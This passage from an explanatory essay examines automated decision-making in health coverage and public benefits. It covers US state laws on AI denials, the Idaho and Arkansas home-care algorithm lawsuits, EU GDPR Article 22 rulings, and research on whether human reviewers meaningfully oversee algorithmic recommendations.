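| Texas, SB 815 (2025) | An automated system may not make a denial "wholly or partly" |

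These wordings could lead to different results for the same denial. Suppose a doctor reads a forecast of 17 days, skims the notes and refuses further care on day 17. The denial would probably satisfy Nebraska's rule, because the forecast was not the sole basis. Under Arizona's rule, the result would depend on whether the doctor exercised any judgement. Under the Texas law, a patient could argue that the system made part of the decision, and the insurer could answer that the system only gave advice and the doctor made the whole decision.

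More rules followed in 2026. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) describes legislatures moving from general AI laws to rules for coverage decisions. Golvala's *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (2026) reports that in September Connecticut announced rules on insurers' use of AI in its health plans for state employees. A state that buys insurance for its own workers can set these conditions as a customer, without regulating the whole market.

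### Home-care formulas in Idaho and Arkansas

Two cases about home care arose after a government replaced individual judgement with a formula. Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set a yearly budget for each adult with a developmental disability, based on an assessment of the person's needs. Many budgets fell, and the state's notices did not explain why. The people affected sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

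Once the plaintiffs obtained the formula, their experts found that the state had discarded about two thirds of its records as incomplete or implausible and built the formula from the rest. In March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill held that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated due process. Under a settlement approved in 2017, Idaho agreed to develop a new method and to explain its decisions properly.

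Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed at home. That year the state switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on their answers to a long questionnaire and assigned everyone in a group the same number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

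The lawsuits exposed several faults in the two systems, and only some of them were mistakes:

| State | Fault | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | The formula rested on incomplete and unreliable records | Error in building the model |
| Idaho | Officials did not regularly check whether budgets met people's needs | Choice about oversight |
| Arkansas | The software miscoded cerebral palsy and failed to account for diabetes | Coding error |
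| Arkansas | Each group received a fixed number of hours | Budget choice |
| Arkansas | Nurses could no longer add hours for a particular person | Staff rule |

Correcting the code in Arkansas would have given some people with cerebral palsy more hours, but it would not have helped people whom the software had grouped correctly but who needed more hours than their group was allotted. How many hours each group should get is a question of money and policy that the algorithm's designers could not answer for the state.

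A federal judge ruled in 2016 that Arkansas's notices failed to explain cuts to people's home care hours. In 2018, in a separate case, a state judge barred the use of the algorithm that set those hours because officials had not properly told the public about it before adopting it. Neither judge had to find that any particular person had received too few hours.

The two cases left room for decisions by formula, although they are often cited as victories for human judgement over algorithms. Winmill objected to an unreliable formula, so he might have accepted a reliable one that people had a fair way to challenge. Arkansas could in principle have readopted the same method after proper public notice. A duty to decide each case individually, like the one in Medicare Advantage, goes further because it requires an assessment of the person even when a formula is accurate and properly adopted.

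### Automated decisions under EU law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, usually with a right to have a person review the case.

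A company could apparently avoid this by having an employee sign each decision, or by letting one firm compute a score and another act on it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed the second possibility in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

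If a European insurer used a contractor's length-of-stay forecast in the same way, the contractor could be responsible under Article 22 even if a doctor at the insurer signed the denial. Someone would have to show how strongly the doctor relied on the forecast, so *SCHUFA* makes evidence about staff behaviour more important.

The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of February 2025 dealt with how people can get evidence about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check suggested she might not pay. The court said she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. An adequate explanation might instead show how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the test of whether a person's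 own facts determined a decision. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling gives Europeans a clearer route to the kind of access that the plaintiffs in *K.W.* had to fight for.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Britain has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but under that law a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

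Even in its original form, Article 22 does not require decisions to be based on individual facts. A clerk who applies a rigid rule to everyone without using a computer doesn't breach it. The Medicare Advantage rule, by contrast, forbids an insurer to ignore the patient's condition, whether a person or a computer makes the decision.

### Whether a human signature is enough

Many of these laws depend on a human reviewer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that staff must keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, though they generally called for reviewers who could disagree with the system, understand it and consider other information.

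Green argued that the research available at the time gave little reason to expect people to oversee automated decisions well. People tend to defer to automated advice, and when they depart from it they often make the result worse. London police, for example, thought that matches from a facial recognition system were right about three times as often as they were. Green also objected that a human reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable and then be blamed for its mistakes.

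The best evidence on the other side came from a software fault. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that scores reports of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 to help its child welfare hotline staff decide which to investigate. After the tool launched in 2016, a glitch made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen.

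Staff caught many of the mistakes. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. They were less successful with scores that were too high. The system marked the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, which staff could skip only if a supervisor agreed. They investigated 66% of all marked reports and still investigated 57% of those marked by mistake.

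A falsely high score exposes a family to an unnecessary investigation. This means the staff corrected errors that harmed families less reliably than they corrected the other errors. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations, and a correctly calculated score can also be wrong. But the comparison is a warning for insurance, where a forecast that is too short harms the patient.

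The working conditions probably explain part of the staff's success. They could hear the caller and look up the family's records, and they had done the job before the tool existed. A naviHealth case manager with a target of staying within 1% of the forecast would have found it much harder to disagree, even with the same formal power to do so. Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per claim on PxDx denials, which is too little time for a meaningful review under any working conditions.

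More recent evidence is mixed. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used a trial in Wisconsin that randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk score before setting bail. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but relying on the algorithm alone would have made them worse, so keeping a human decision-maker was worthwhile there.

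The rate at which reviewers overrule the software is as ambiguous as an overturn rate, though companies often cite it to defend their reviewers. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A careful team that reads every file and overrules exactly those 50 has an override rate of 5%. So does a careless team that overrules 50 at random to look independent, even though it catches only two or three of the mistakes.

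Reviewers who judge each case themselves differ from those who defer to the tool in how they respond when it is wrong. Allegheny County learned by accident how its staff respond, but an insurer could test this deliberately by giving reviewers closed files with altered forecasts and checking whether their decisions follow the forecast or the notes. The test would put no patient at risk, and a regulator could require it without seeing the source code. Green similarly proposed that agencies should have to show that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and get public approval for its use.

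A bill in the US House of Representatives would put more of this burden on the individual reviewer. According to Skeete's summary, *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, a licensed professional would have to evaluate the patient independently and could not presume that the software was right. Denial notices would also have to disclose whether the insurer used AI, what the AI did and who reviewed the result. Patients would then know whether to ask about a forecast, but they could not learn from the notice whether the reviewer had been free to ignore it.
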